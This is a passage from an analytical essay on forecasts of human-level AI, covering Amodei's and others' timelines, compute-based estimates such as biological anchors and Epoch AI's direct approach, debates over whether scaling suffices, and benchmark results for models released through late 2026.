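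Month-long programming tasks differ from a month of work in most jobs, which Todd considers the strongest argument against his view. Reinforcement learning works best when success is quick to verify, but much knowledge work consists of long, ill-defined projects that depend on knowing an organisation. If coding takes half of an engineer's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the engineer's total output only about doubles. Todd replies that models are also improving at messy work, though from a lower starting point.

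### Amodei's forecasts, 2023 to 2026

Dario Amodei has forecast the arrival of human-level AI several times by extrapolating from past progress. In August 2023 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the timing depended on the threshold, and that a model that seemed like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation could arrive in two or three years. In January 2025 he said he was more confident than ever that "powerful capabilities" were two to three years away. Early that year he also wrote that AI would resemble a country of highly intelligent people possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030.

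His standard has risen since 2023. He now speaks of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* he asks readers to picture 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He wrote that this could be one to two years away or "considerably further out". Because the target changed, his repeated forecast of about two years is not simply one postponed prediction.

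A short review, *Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology*, lists five properties of the systems Amodei describes: they are smarter than top experts in most fields, act on their own for long periods, use digital tools, coordinate many copies and work much faster than people. The reviewer regards tool use as well advanced but sees significant obstacles to superior intelligence, long-term autonomy and coordination, which again suggests that skills do not all improve together.

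Amodei's reasoning goes back to 2017, when he proposed what he calls the "big blob of compute" hypothesis. According to the notes *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), it holds that a few ingredients matter most, including raw compute, plenty of good data, long training and an objective that keeps working at larger scale. He believes reinforcement learning scales the same way as pretraining. In February 2026 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the exponential had gone about as he expected, give or take a year or two.

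Amodei's January essay, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), states the extrapolation most clearly. If the exponential continues, he writes, AI "cannot possibly be more than a few years" from being better than people at essentially everything. He adds that continuation "is not certain" but is supported by a decade-long record. Even if the exponential continues, Amodei still has to judge how close the models are to human level, as Anthropic's staff did in 2023.

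### Dates and probabilities

| Forecast | What should arrive | When | Stated likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, August 2023 | A model that resembles an educated person for an hour | Two or three years | "Could" |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | A model that can do an AI researcher's job | By the end of 2027 | "Strikingly plausible" |
| Kaplan, June 2024 | AI better than people at theoretical physics research | By the end of the decade | "Plausible" |
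| Amodei, February 2026 | A "country of geniuses" | Within ten years, perhaps one to three | 90% within ten years |
| Todd, October 2026 | AI with transformative effects | In the next few years | Roughly 40% |

Amodei's 90% comes from *Dario Amodei* (2026), another set of notes on the February interview. This forecast is less confident than his earlier "almost certainly" by 2030. Todd gives a further 30% to a scenario in which progress slows but AI still reaches the same point before 2036, and 30% to everything else. He assumes no major pause and warns that his numbers can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day. He also puts the chance of AGI itself by 2035 above 50%, and thinks anyone who gives it less than 10% by 2030 is clearly overconfident.

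A forecast that gives a date but no probability is hard to score. If no model can do an AI researcher's job by the end of 2027, Aschenbrenner can reply that he only called it plausible. Todd's 40% lets a reader compare his confidence with someone else's, though one outcome will not show whether the figure was right.

### "This decade or bust"

In an addendum to the chapter, Aschenbrenner makes a separate argument about timing that doesn't depend on the school-age comparisons. He had once thought it unreasonable to expect AGI in this particular decade, since nobody knows what it takes. He changed his mind because he came to think people should spread their uncertainty over OOMs of effective compute instead of over years. He expected more than 10 OOMs this decade, while Moore's law in its heyday gave 1 to 1.5 a decade.

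Much of that growth can happen only once. Companies can raise spending on a cluster from millions of dollars to hundreds of billions, but then the size of the economy limits them. Chip designers can specialise chips for AI and switch to less precise numbers, but the gains run out. AI companies can hire most of the world's best technical researchers, but then few are left to recruit.

Suppose, for example, that at the end of 2026 someone believes AGI needs between 0 and 10 more OOMs of effective compute, with every amount equally likely. Suppose also that effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year until the end of 2030 and by 0.25 OOMs a year after that.

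| End of year | OOMs added since 2026 | Chance that AGI has arrived | Chance of arrival in that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2030 | 4 | 40% | 10% |
| 2031 | 4.25 | 42.5% | 2.5% |
| 2034 | 5 | 50% | 2.5% |
| 2040 | 6.5 | 65% | 2.5% |

The yearly chance of AGI falls by three quarters when growth slows. The most likely years are therefore all before 2031, but the cumulative chance doesn't reach 50% until the end of 2034. Aschenbrenner likewise accepts that people can reasonably disagree about the median date, but thinks the single most likely year should fall late in this decade.

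The result depends on assigning substantial probability to the next few orders of magnitude (OOMs). At the same growth rates, someone who thinks AGI needs at least 6 more OOMs would give it no chance before the end of 2038. Rapid growth therefore makes this decade special only for people who already think AGI may be within reach. The argument also matters less to anyone who thinks AGI depends mainly on an idea that more compute won't supply, although more researchers and larger experiments might help find it.

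Todd makes a similar case and puts the turning point around 2028–2032. AI chips already use around half of the most advanced production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them, so their production can't keep growing by displacing phone chips. If the supply of chipmaking machines limits output growth to 20% a year from 2029, and chips become 30% more efficient each year, computing power would grow by about 50% a year instead of multiplying by three to five. Growth in the research workforce would probably slow in the early 2030s too. Progress that used to take two years could then take five to seven.

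The one exception he allows is that AI systems might by then earn enough to pay for new factories and power plants, or do enough AI research to make up for the shortage of people. In that case progress could continue at its old pace or speed up, and the yearly chance of AGI would not fall after 2030.

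## Estimates of the compute that human-level ability would need, and doubts that compute is enough

Anthropic's staff used intuition to judge how far Claude was from human level, and Aschenbrenner used school ages. Other researchers have tried to calculate the distance by choosing a measurable stand-in for human-level ability, then using a scaling law or a trend in test scores to estimate the training compute a model would need to reach it. Their estimates range from about the footnote's 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP to more than a hundred million times that. Some well-known AI researchers reject these estimates altogether because they think today's kind of model would fall short of people however much compute it had.

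### Matching people at predicting text

Gwern made an early estimate in 2020. He reasoned that a model that predicted any text as well as a person would have to understand what a person understands. Most of the early fall in loss comes from learning spelling, grammar and common phrases, and the small remainder contains the hard cases. For example, a model that guesses at random whether to call Janelle "he" or "she" has a loss less than 0.02 bits per character higher than a model that always gets it right, but any reader would notice the mistake.

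Gwern guessed that GPT-3's loss of 1.73 nats was twice a human's. Halving that loss would take about 2,200,000 times GPT-3's compute, or 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP, according to the GPT-3 scaling formula. That would have cost around $10 trillion in 2020. Such a run would be possible in 2027 if the compute in the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months. Gwern called the extrapolation irresponsible.

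The weakest input to Gwern's estimate is the assumption that GPT-3's loss was twice a human's. He found no human results for the text used to fit the formula, so he inferred the ratio from scattered figures for other texts, including an unsourced OpenAI claim. Because loss falls slowly as compute increases, a small error in the ratio changes the estimate greatly. If GPT-3's loss was 1.5 times a human's, the estimate drops to 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and if it was 2.5 times, the estimate rises to 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

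Gwern's calculation also mixes units, because the human figures he collected are perplexities but he halves the loss. Halving GPT-3's perplexity would lower its loss by only 0.69 nats, which would take 43,000 times its compute, or 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. This is coincidentally close to the footnote's figure for 2028. The formula also has no minimum loss. Under the Chinchilla law, which has an irreducible loss of about 1.8 nats, no amount of compute would bring the loss down to Gwern's human level of 0.86.

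*Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) presents a debate between an invented sceptic and an invented believer. The sceptic claims that models are already better than people at predicting the next token. If that is right, models passed Gwern's threshold without reaching human level at much else.

### Extending the test scores

In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Lukas Finnveden extrapolated test scores instead. He put the eight GPT-3 models' results in 11 categories, such as translation and reading comprehension, on a common scale from random guessing to the best achievable score. He plotted these scores against the logarithm of each model's loss and extended the trends with straight lines and S-shaped curves. He then used Kaplan and colleagues' formulas to calculate the compute needed to reach each loss.

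Finnveden concluded that near-perfect scores would take at least three orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3, and that developers would more likely than not reach them with five or six, or about 3 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. He thought better software might reduce the requirement by about one order of magnitude, even after allowing for a shortage of text. The fitted curves are the weak point of this estimate, since noisy scores from the lower half of an S-curve make it hard to predict when the curve will flatten.

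In 2023, Finnveden checked his curves against two newer models, Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-4. He also replaced Kaplan and colleagues' formulas with the Chinchilla law, which by itself implied faster progress. PaLM 2's average score was close to what he would have predicted. OpenAI had published GPT-4 scores on only four of his more than 20 tests. On average, GPT-4 was on trend across those four. It did better than expected on school science questions, worse on two reading tests and about as expected on choosing the endings of stories.

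This is encouraging for the method, but it tests only a small part of the extrapolation. GPT-4 used roughly 64 times as much compute as GPT-3, which is 1.8 of the five or six orders of magnitude. It also benefited from better algorithms and post-training, which should have put it above a trend based on compute alone.

Finnveden's estimate is low partly because its target, near-perfect scores, is easier to reach than human-level AI. He thought such scores would give little direct evidence of long-term planning or original scientific ideas, and he expected a model that achieved them to remain much worse than people at many important tasks. It could probably take over customer service and routine assistant work, but not most of the economy.

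### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report from 2020, starts from the human brain. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. As *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* summarises it, Cotra's central method has three steps:

1. Estimate how many operations the brain performs each second, add an order of magnitude because artificial networks are probably less efficient, and convert the result into a number of parameters.
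2. Use scaling laws to estimate how many training examples a network of that size needs.
3. Multiply by the effective horizon length, which is how much data it takes to tell whether a change to the model has helped.

The horizon for next-token prediction is a single token, which a person reads in about a quarter of a second. A skill whose results show only after seven hours has a horizon 100,000 times as long, and training it takes 100,000 times the compute.

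Cotra's 80% interval for the number of parameters ran from 3 × 10¹¹ to 10¹⁸, with a midpoint of about 5 × 10¹⁴ on a logarithmic scale. Training a network of that middle size on 20 tokens per parameter, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, would take very roughly 4 × 10³¹ FLOP for a one-token horizon and 4 × 10³⁶ for a seven-hour one. The most extreme combinations range from 10²⁵ FLOP for the smallest network with the short horizon, which the best models of 2023 had already passed, to 10⁴³ for the largest network with the long horizon.

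A range this wide is compatible with almost any forecast. Finnveden also doubted whether horizon length was a coherent idea. In 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because she had come to think training on short tasks might be enough.

### The direct approach

In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed the "direct approach", which uses a scaling law without any comparison to the brain. In *A proposed method for forecasting TAI*, Barnett argues that if nobody can tell a model's work from an expert's, the model must be as competent as the expert, since any lack of competence would eventually show. He uses the example of writing scientific papers because AI that automated science would probably be transformative.

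Convergence Analysis' *Now this is forecasting* illustrates the idea with chess. Suppose a grandmaster has to decide from the moves alone whether a player is a machine. If most games end within 100 moves and the grandmaster needs 250 moves to be confident, then for practical purposes the machine plays like a grandmaster.

For text, the calculation goes like this:

1. **Loss as evidence.** The reducible loss, R, measures the gap between the model's probabilities and those of real human text. It is also the average amount of evidence, in nats, that each token of human text gives an ideal judge that a person wrote it.
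2. **An ideal judge.** Going from even odds to 90% confidence takes ln 9, or 2.2 nats of evidence. The judge reaches the wrong conclusion one time in ten, which brings the average down to 1.76 nats. The judge therefore needs about 1.76/R tokens.
3. **A human judge.** People use evidence less efficiently, so they need s times as much text, where s is called the slowdown factor.
4. **Compute.** Choose how long the model must pass for an expert, work out the R that this requires, and use the Chinchilla law to find the compute.

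Steps 1 to 3 give the length of text, k, over which a model passes for an expert:

k = 1.76 × s / R

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses a median of 53 for s. The next table combines this value with the reducible losses from the corrected Chinchilla formula for the models in the footnote.

| Model | Reducible loss (nats) | Tokens an ideal judge needs | Tokens a human expert needs |
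|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.469 | 4 | 200 |
| GPT-3 | 0.175 | 10 | 530 |
| Best models of 2023 | 0.087 | 20 | 1,100 |
| Largest models of 2028 | 0.025 | 70 | 3,700 |

An average scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens, so the largest models of 2028 would pass for an expert for two thirds of one. To do so for the whole paper, a model would need a reducible loss of 0.017 and about 1.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP, ten times the figure in the footnote. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues originally published, the requirement would be 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, so Besiroglu's later correction of those constants cuts it more than a hundredfold.

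The choice of text length matters even more. Epoch AI's 80% range runs from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, and the corrected formula gives 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the low end and 1.5 × 10³⁸ FLOP at the high end. Making the text ten times longer multiplies the compute by about 400,000.

The slowdown factor has an equally strong effect, and Epoch AI calls it perhaps the most subjective input. It comes from an internal poll with 15th and 85th percentiles of about 10 and 290, a difference that changes the required compute by eight orders of magnitude. Barnett suggests judging the factor from experience with Chinchilla. Someone who thinks Chinchilla could reason coherently for the length of a tweet, but not of a short blog post, should choose a factor between 10 and 50. Reasoning this way, he reached a central estimate of 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and a "reasonable hard upper bound" of about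 10⁴⁰.

Epoch AI describes its results as soft upper bounds, because a model can be competent without resembling a person. A chess program can beat every grandmaster and still be easy to recognise as a machine. Developers might also find a way to automate research that takes less compute than imitating researchers.

The bound is only as reliable as the scaling law behind it. That law describes web text, not scientific papers, and a reducible loss of 0.017 nats is within the random variation between training runs. One commenter on Barnett's post added that if developers have already used most scientific papers, training on more text of other kinds could lower the average loss without making the model a better scientist.

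Epoch AI adjusted its distribution downwards to allow for the upper bound and combined it with projections of spending, chips and algorithms. The resulting model gives a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 85% by 2050, though Epoch AI warns that these are not its authors' overall views. When Convergence Analysis tried other plausible values for the length and the slowdown factor, the median date moved a few decades later. Barnett thought the whole approach would most likely prove useless for forecasting.

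### The estimates on one scale

| Estimate | What the model could do | Training compute (FLOP) | Algorithms of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's footnote, for 2028 | Most tasks at human level | 1.6 × 10²⁸ | – |
| Finnveden | Near-perfect scores on GPT-3's tests | 3 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 2020 |
| Direct approach, corrected formula | Pass for an expert over one scientific paper | 1.7 × 10²⁹ | 2022 |
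| Gwern | Predict text as well as a person | 7 × 10²⁹ | 2020 |
| Barnett's central range | Transform the economy | 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ | 2022 |
| Biological anchors, middle-sized network | Transform the economy | 4 × 10³¹ to 4 × 10³⁶ | 2020 |

All the estimates are higher than the footnote's figure, but the footnote doesn't account for improvements in algorithms. If these make compute 3x more effective each year, a run of 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028 would be equivalent to 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP with the methods of 2023, or about 10³² with those of 2020. The largest models of 2028 would then exceed the figures for Finnveden, Gwern and the single paper, and reach the lower end of the two widest ranges.

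Whether developers cover the rest of those ranges depends on how long growth lasts. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, developers would get from 4 × 10³⁰ to Barnett's 10³⁵ in under five years. If growth slowed to a quarter of an order of magnitude a year, the same increase would take almost 18 years.

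All of these calculations still depend on intuition. Anthropic had to guess where human level is, while the others had to guess a human's loss, the right horizon or how slow a judge is. Each guess can change the answer by several orders of magnitude. Still, the comparison suggests that a thousandfold increase in compute would probably not be enough with the methods of 2023, at least for a model that has to imitate experts over long tasks.

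Some forecasters reject the method itself. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* examines forecasts from the XPT, a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. Epoch AI's model implied transformative AI by 2070 even with the participants' own forecasts of spending and algorithmic progress as inputs. The participants gave transformative AI less than a 20% chance by then, so they must have doubted something more basic than the growth rates.

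### Whether scaling continues, and whether it suffices

Doubts about scaling often combine two claims. One is that the trend will stop because developers will run out of text, chips or money. The other is that it could continue for many more orders of magnitude without producing human-level AI.

In Patel's debate between a sceptic and a believer, the sceptic argues first that there is too little text. He says an AI able to write a scientific paper would take 10³⁵ FLOP to train, and five orders of magnitude more data than seems to exist. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives an ideal amount of about 4 × 10¹⁷ tokens for such a run, almost 800 times Epoch AI's estimate for the indexed web. The believer answers that anyone whose main objection is the lack of text has made an extraordinary concession, that a simple program would have produced a human-level mind if the internet were bigger.

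The sceptic then argues that models are not really generalising, because they have been trained on as much text as a person could read in 20,000 years and still reason poorly. He adds that two billion years' worth might not be enough either, an objection that finding more text would not answer.

The claim that scaling will continue and the claim that it will be enough also need different evidence. Another point on a smooth curve supports the first, but is weak evidence about abilities that the curve doesn't measure. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, published in July 2026, there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. The best-known sceptics therefore mainly question whether scaling is enough. Genewein and colleagues are less sure that it will continue, and think the current approach might equally reach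 its natural limits by the end of the decade.

Different definitions of AGI explain only part of the dispute. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

### What more compute might not supply

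Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said before he left the company in 2025, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, helped to start the era of scaling with his work on AlexNet. He now calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and says the field has returned to an "age of research", only with big computers. Transformer sets out a case for such views, which is that language models seem to lack four things that people have.

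People learn from much less data than current AI systems do. A teenager in Florida needs 50 hours of supervised practice to qualify for a driving licence, while a language model that has read every book on driving still can't drive. Learning from experience instead of text is not enough to close this gap, since Waymo's self-driving system does learn from experience but has driven more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. Gwern points out, however, that larger models learn more from each example, so scaling narrows the gap, though nobody has shown that it would close it.

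People also keep learning, but developers freeze a model's parameters after training, so the model doesn't gain lasting skills from its work as an employee does. This objection is harder to answer with the scaling argument, because a scaling law predicts how good a model is when training ends, and a lower loss doesn't let the model keep updating its parameters afterward. GPT-3's ability to learn from examples in its prompt is a partial answer, since it came from scale, but the model loses what it learns this way once the prompt is gone.

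One attempt to measure AGI supports the sceptics on this point. Sarma and colleagues describe a test by Dan Hendrycks and others that scores AI systems on ten areas of human cognition. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, a large gain in about two and a half years. But critical deficits remained in basic areas such as long-term memory, so the average can rise quickly even when a necessary ability barely improves.

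LeCun's remedy is a world model, a system that learns how the world works by observing it and can predict the results of its actions. His design, JEPA, compresses what it observes into an abstract summary and predicts that instead of every word or pixel. A robot using one version, V-JEPA 2, moved specific objects on command without having seen those objects before. This is a promising result on short physical tasks, but it doesn't show that such systems can plan a product launch, or that language models can't build adequate world models. As evidence that they can, Patel's believer cites a small transformer trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the state of the board from inside the network, though nobody had told it the rules.

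The last complaint is that language models are often unreliable on long tasks with many steps. Supporters of world models suspect the cause is a poor grasp of cause and effect. This is the weakest of the four complaints as an argument against scaling, because reliability is a matter of degree. In 2023 Patel's sceptic pointed out that GPT-4 solved only 1.7% of the real software problems in the SWE-bench test. Later models did far better and still used the transformer.

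The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since at least 2022 that AGI needs new architectures. His March 2026 piece *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* treats a remark by OpenAI's chief executive as an admission. In the passage Marcus quotes, Altman bets that someone will find an architecture that improves on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs, but he doesn't say that AGI depends on it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer was worth about a 350-fold increase in compute at the scale of a notable 2023 model, so a second gain of that size would add 2.5 orders of magnitude of effective compute and make scaling more powerful.

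Marcus adds that scaling has not led to AGI. That was true, but the footnote's thousandfold increase was not expected until 2028, and its estimate for human-level AI extends to 2033.

### Fallen walls and new paradigms

Defenders of scaling reply that critics have announced limits before. Patel mentions the psychologist Steven Pinker, who described failures of common sense in ChatGPT that GPT-4 no longer showed a month later. The believer asks why there would be a fundamental limit between mediocre and advanced reasoning when models had already passed the supposed limits at lower levels of ability.

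This record is a good reason to distrust confident claims about what language models will never do, but it is weaker evidence about the abilities now in dispute. Anthropic's founders saw five walls in 2019, and in 2023 the company named only two as fallen. The other three were speed of learning, transfer between tasks and long-term memory, which are close to what sceptics still find missing.

Scott Alexander offers a different reply in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026). He grants for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm and asks how long one would take. He estimates this with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably continue for about as long as it already has. The transformer was nine years old, so the median wait for an equally important advance is nine more years. If AGI needs a discovery as large as modern deep learning, which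 he dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 years.

As a formula, the chance that an era which has lasted t years ends within the next s years is s/(t + s). This gives a 25% chance of an advance on the scale of the transformer within three years, and a 25% chance of one on the scale of deep learning within about five. Alexander notes that people who expect language models to reach AGI think it will take about that long.

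He also expects little delay between discovery and use. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but companies spent most of that time scaling up, and the data centres now exist. If language models stop improving, he predicts that companies will spend a few confused months trying out the ideas they already have, then resume scaling from where they left off. Extrapolating from language models could then give roughly the right date even if language models never reach AGI.

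Lindy's law is a weak basis for a probability because it uses only the age of the current paradigm and no information about how hard the missing problem is. A discovery as important as the transformer might also solve the wrong problem, or AGI might need several such discoveries. Alexander thinks the growing number of researchers, and eventually help from AI itself, should bring the next advance sooner than the rule implies, but he does not measure that effect.

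Even so, his reply weakens the objection to the footnote's ten-year estimate. The same formula gives about a 44% chance of an advance on the scale of the transformer between 2026 and 2033. If only one such advance in four supplied what language models lack, and companies could scale it up at once, the chance would be 11%, slightly above Anthropic's "greater than 10%". The reply is a much weaker defence of the forecast about 2028, which assumes that a thousand times more compute for the existing kind of model could be enough.

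## What models released since 2023 show

Anthropic tied human-level performance to a thousandfold increase in compute. At 4x a year, that increase would take until March 2028, so models released by November 2026 can't be used to judge whether Anthropic was right. At that rate, the largest models in November 2026 would have covered 2.2 of the 3 orders of magnitude, but nobody outside the companies knows whether any model has.

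Models released since 2023 can still be used to test two parts of the argument: that models would keep improving by large amounts, and that more training compute would be the main reason. Test scores are enough to check the first, but checking the second requires models that differ in training compute and little else, and companies have released almost no such models.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

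The footnote gave no common measure of ability for GPT-2, GPT-3 and Claude. For models since GPT-4, one of the broadest is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

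C is the model's capability (its ECI score), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, meaning how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI gives the example of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score about 25% on it, and a model with an ECI of 150 about 72%.

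Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the table of scores. It then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The calculation doesn't use compute or release dates, so any link between the index and either of them comes from the scores. The index can be used to measure how fast models are improving, but not how far they are from human level, because no point on the scale represents it.

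| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

GPT-4 held the record for almost a year, and progress stayed slow until reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason before answering. Bogaart and colleagues report that Fable 5.2 is above even the faster trend but caution that it is only one data point. The record rose by about 15 points a year from GPT-5 to Fable 5, then by 11.5 points in the five months from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, a rate of about 27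 points a year. That could be an acceleration, but the faster rate is calculated from only two models, and the 90% interval for Fable 5's score alone is more than 6 points wide. Epoch AI also changed its statistical method in November 2026, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about 1 point on average.

Models have kept improving by large amounts since GPT-4. GPT-4 scored about 13 points higher than the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored about 113. Fable 5.2 scored 48 points higher than GPT-4, a gain 3.6 times as large. The early scores are rough, and the interval for GPT-3.5 Turbo runs from 105 to 118, but the later gain is much larger than the earlier one for any score in that range.

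### Time horizons and unfamiliar games

METR times skilled people on software and research tasks, then finds the task length, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. It calls this length the model's time horizon. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, puts the doubling time of the 50% horizon at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025.

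The best models have since reached horizons too long for METR to measure reliably. METR needs tasks long enough for a model to fail at many of them, and few of its tasks take people more than a working day. Greenblatt warned in August 2025 that the tasks might stop being useful for measuring horizons beyond about 8 hours. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable, and an early version of Claude Mythos reached that level in the spring of 2026. The 80% horizon is shorter for any given model, so it remains usable for longer. Greenblatt expects time horizons to lose their clear meaning once models can reliably do month-long tasks, because the length of a task will then be a poor guide to whether an AI can do it.

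ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can learn something new. It puts the model in a game-like environment without instructions, where it has to work out the rules and the goal. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that human testers solve essentially all of the environments. Astra scored 99.9% and needed fewer moves than a typical person on 96% of the levels, but it did so with software that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. It scored 62.7% on the standard version of the test, which removes that reasoning after every move so that companies' models can be compared fairly.

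The 37-point difference came entirely from software around the model, with no extra training. The standard version handicaps Astra in a way that it doesn't handicap human players, so 99.9% may be the better measure of what a customer could get from it. But only the lower score can be compared with those of other companies' models. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the test's organisers say that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the puzzles are closed and predictable, unlike the real world.

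Speed of learning was one of the five walls that Anthropic's founders named in 2019, and ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence that models are getting past it. But in July 2026 Bogaart and colleagues introduced EBR-bench, which tests whether models get better at a complex board game with repeated attempts, and found that the models struggled to learn from experience.

### Tests closer to paid work

Anthropic's forecast was about most tasks, and puzzles and programming problems cover few of them. OpenAI's GDPval covers a wider range, with assignments from 44 occupations. Its score is the percentage of assignments on which judges consider the model's work at least as good as a professional's. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* gives 38.8% for GPT-5 and 70.9% for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released four months later, in December 2025. OpenAI called GPT-5.2 the first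 model to perform at or above expert level on well-specified tasks.

"Well-specified" is an important condition because each assignment comes with a complete brief, whereas an employee often has to find out what a client or manager wants. OpenAI has since built a second version of GDPval with longer projects from fields such as consulting and finance. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 6.2 points higher on this version than GPT-6 Astra.

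Scores on other tests of this kind are lower. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a whole workflow. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam and 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that the comparison with Fable is uneven because OpenAI's model attempted all 122 tasks, while Fable's score covers only 113. The leaderboard excluded nine that had used a substitute model.

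Reliability is also still limited. On a benchmark of questions about real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly in all five attempts. It got the other 37.5% wrong at least once, and an analyst with that record would need someone to check the work.

These results are impressive but fall short of human level on most tasks, and the developer itself reported most of them. AI had also not had large effects on output or employment by October 2026.

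### How the forecasters did

In October 2026, Todd scored his own AI forecasts and other people's in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the general public were furthest off. AI experts were closer but still expected slower progress than occurred. Only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic. Advances they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

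| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

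Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's but still much too low. He gives two reasons. In early 2025 he was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. When scores follow an S-curve, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so models that barely score on a test can be closer to high scores than they seem.

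The biggest surprise was AI's progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one, though mathematicians may take years to validate the proof.

Todd chose which forecasts to review, and most of them concern benchmarks or revenue. Forecasters did better on jobs and economic output, where most, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have little effect so far. So the record is good evidence that people underestimate AI's test scores, but weaker evidence that they underestimate how soon AI will do most work.

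The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel on which Todd made many of these predictions. When it surveyed the panel in April and May 2026, the median expert still dated AGI to 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The institute sets a high standard for AGI, which must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A median of 2050 is also compatible with Anthropic's estimate of a greater than 10% chance by 2033.

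### GPT-4.5 and the return to pretraining

Fast progress doesn't show that compute caused it. The closest thing to a public test is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 and trained with about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. It did not reason before answering, so its results show roughly what a bigger pretraining run could do by itself. The scores below, from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), include those of o3-mini, a small reasoning model released a month earlier.

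| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA: advanced science questions | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024: competition mathematics | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond: freelance programming jobs | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| MMMLU: exam questions in many languages | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |

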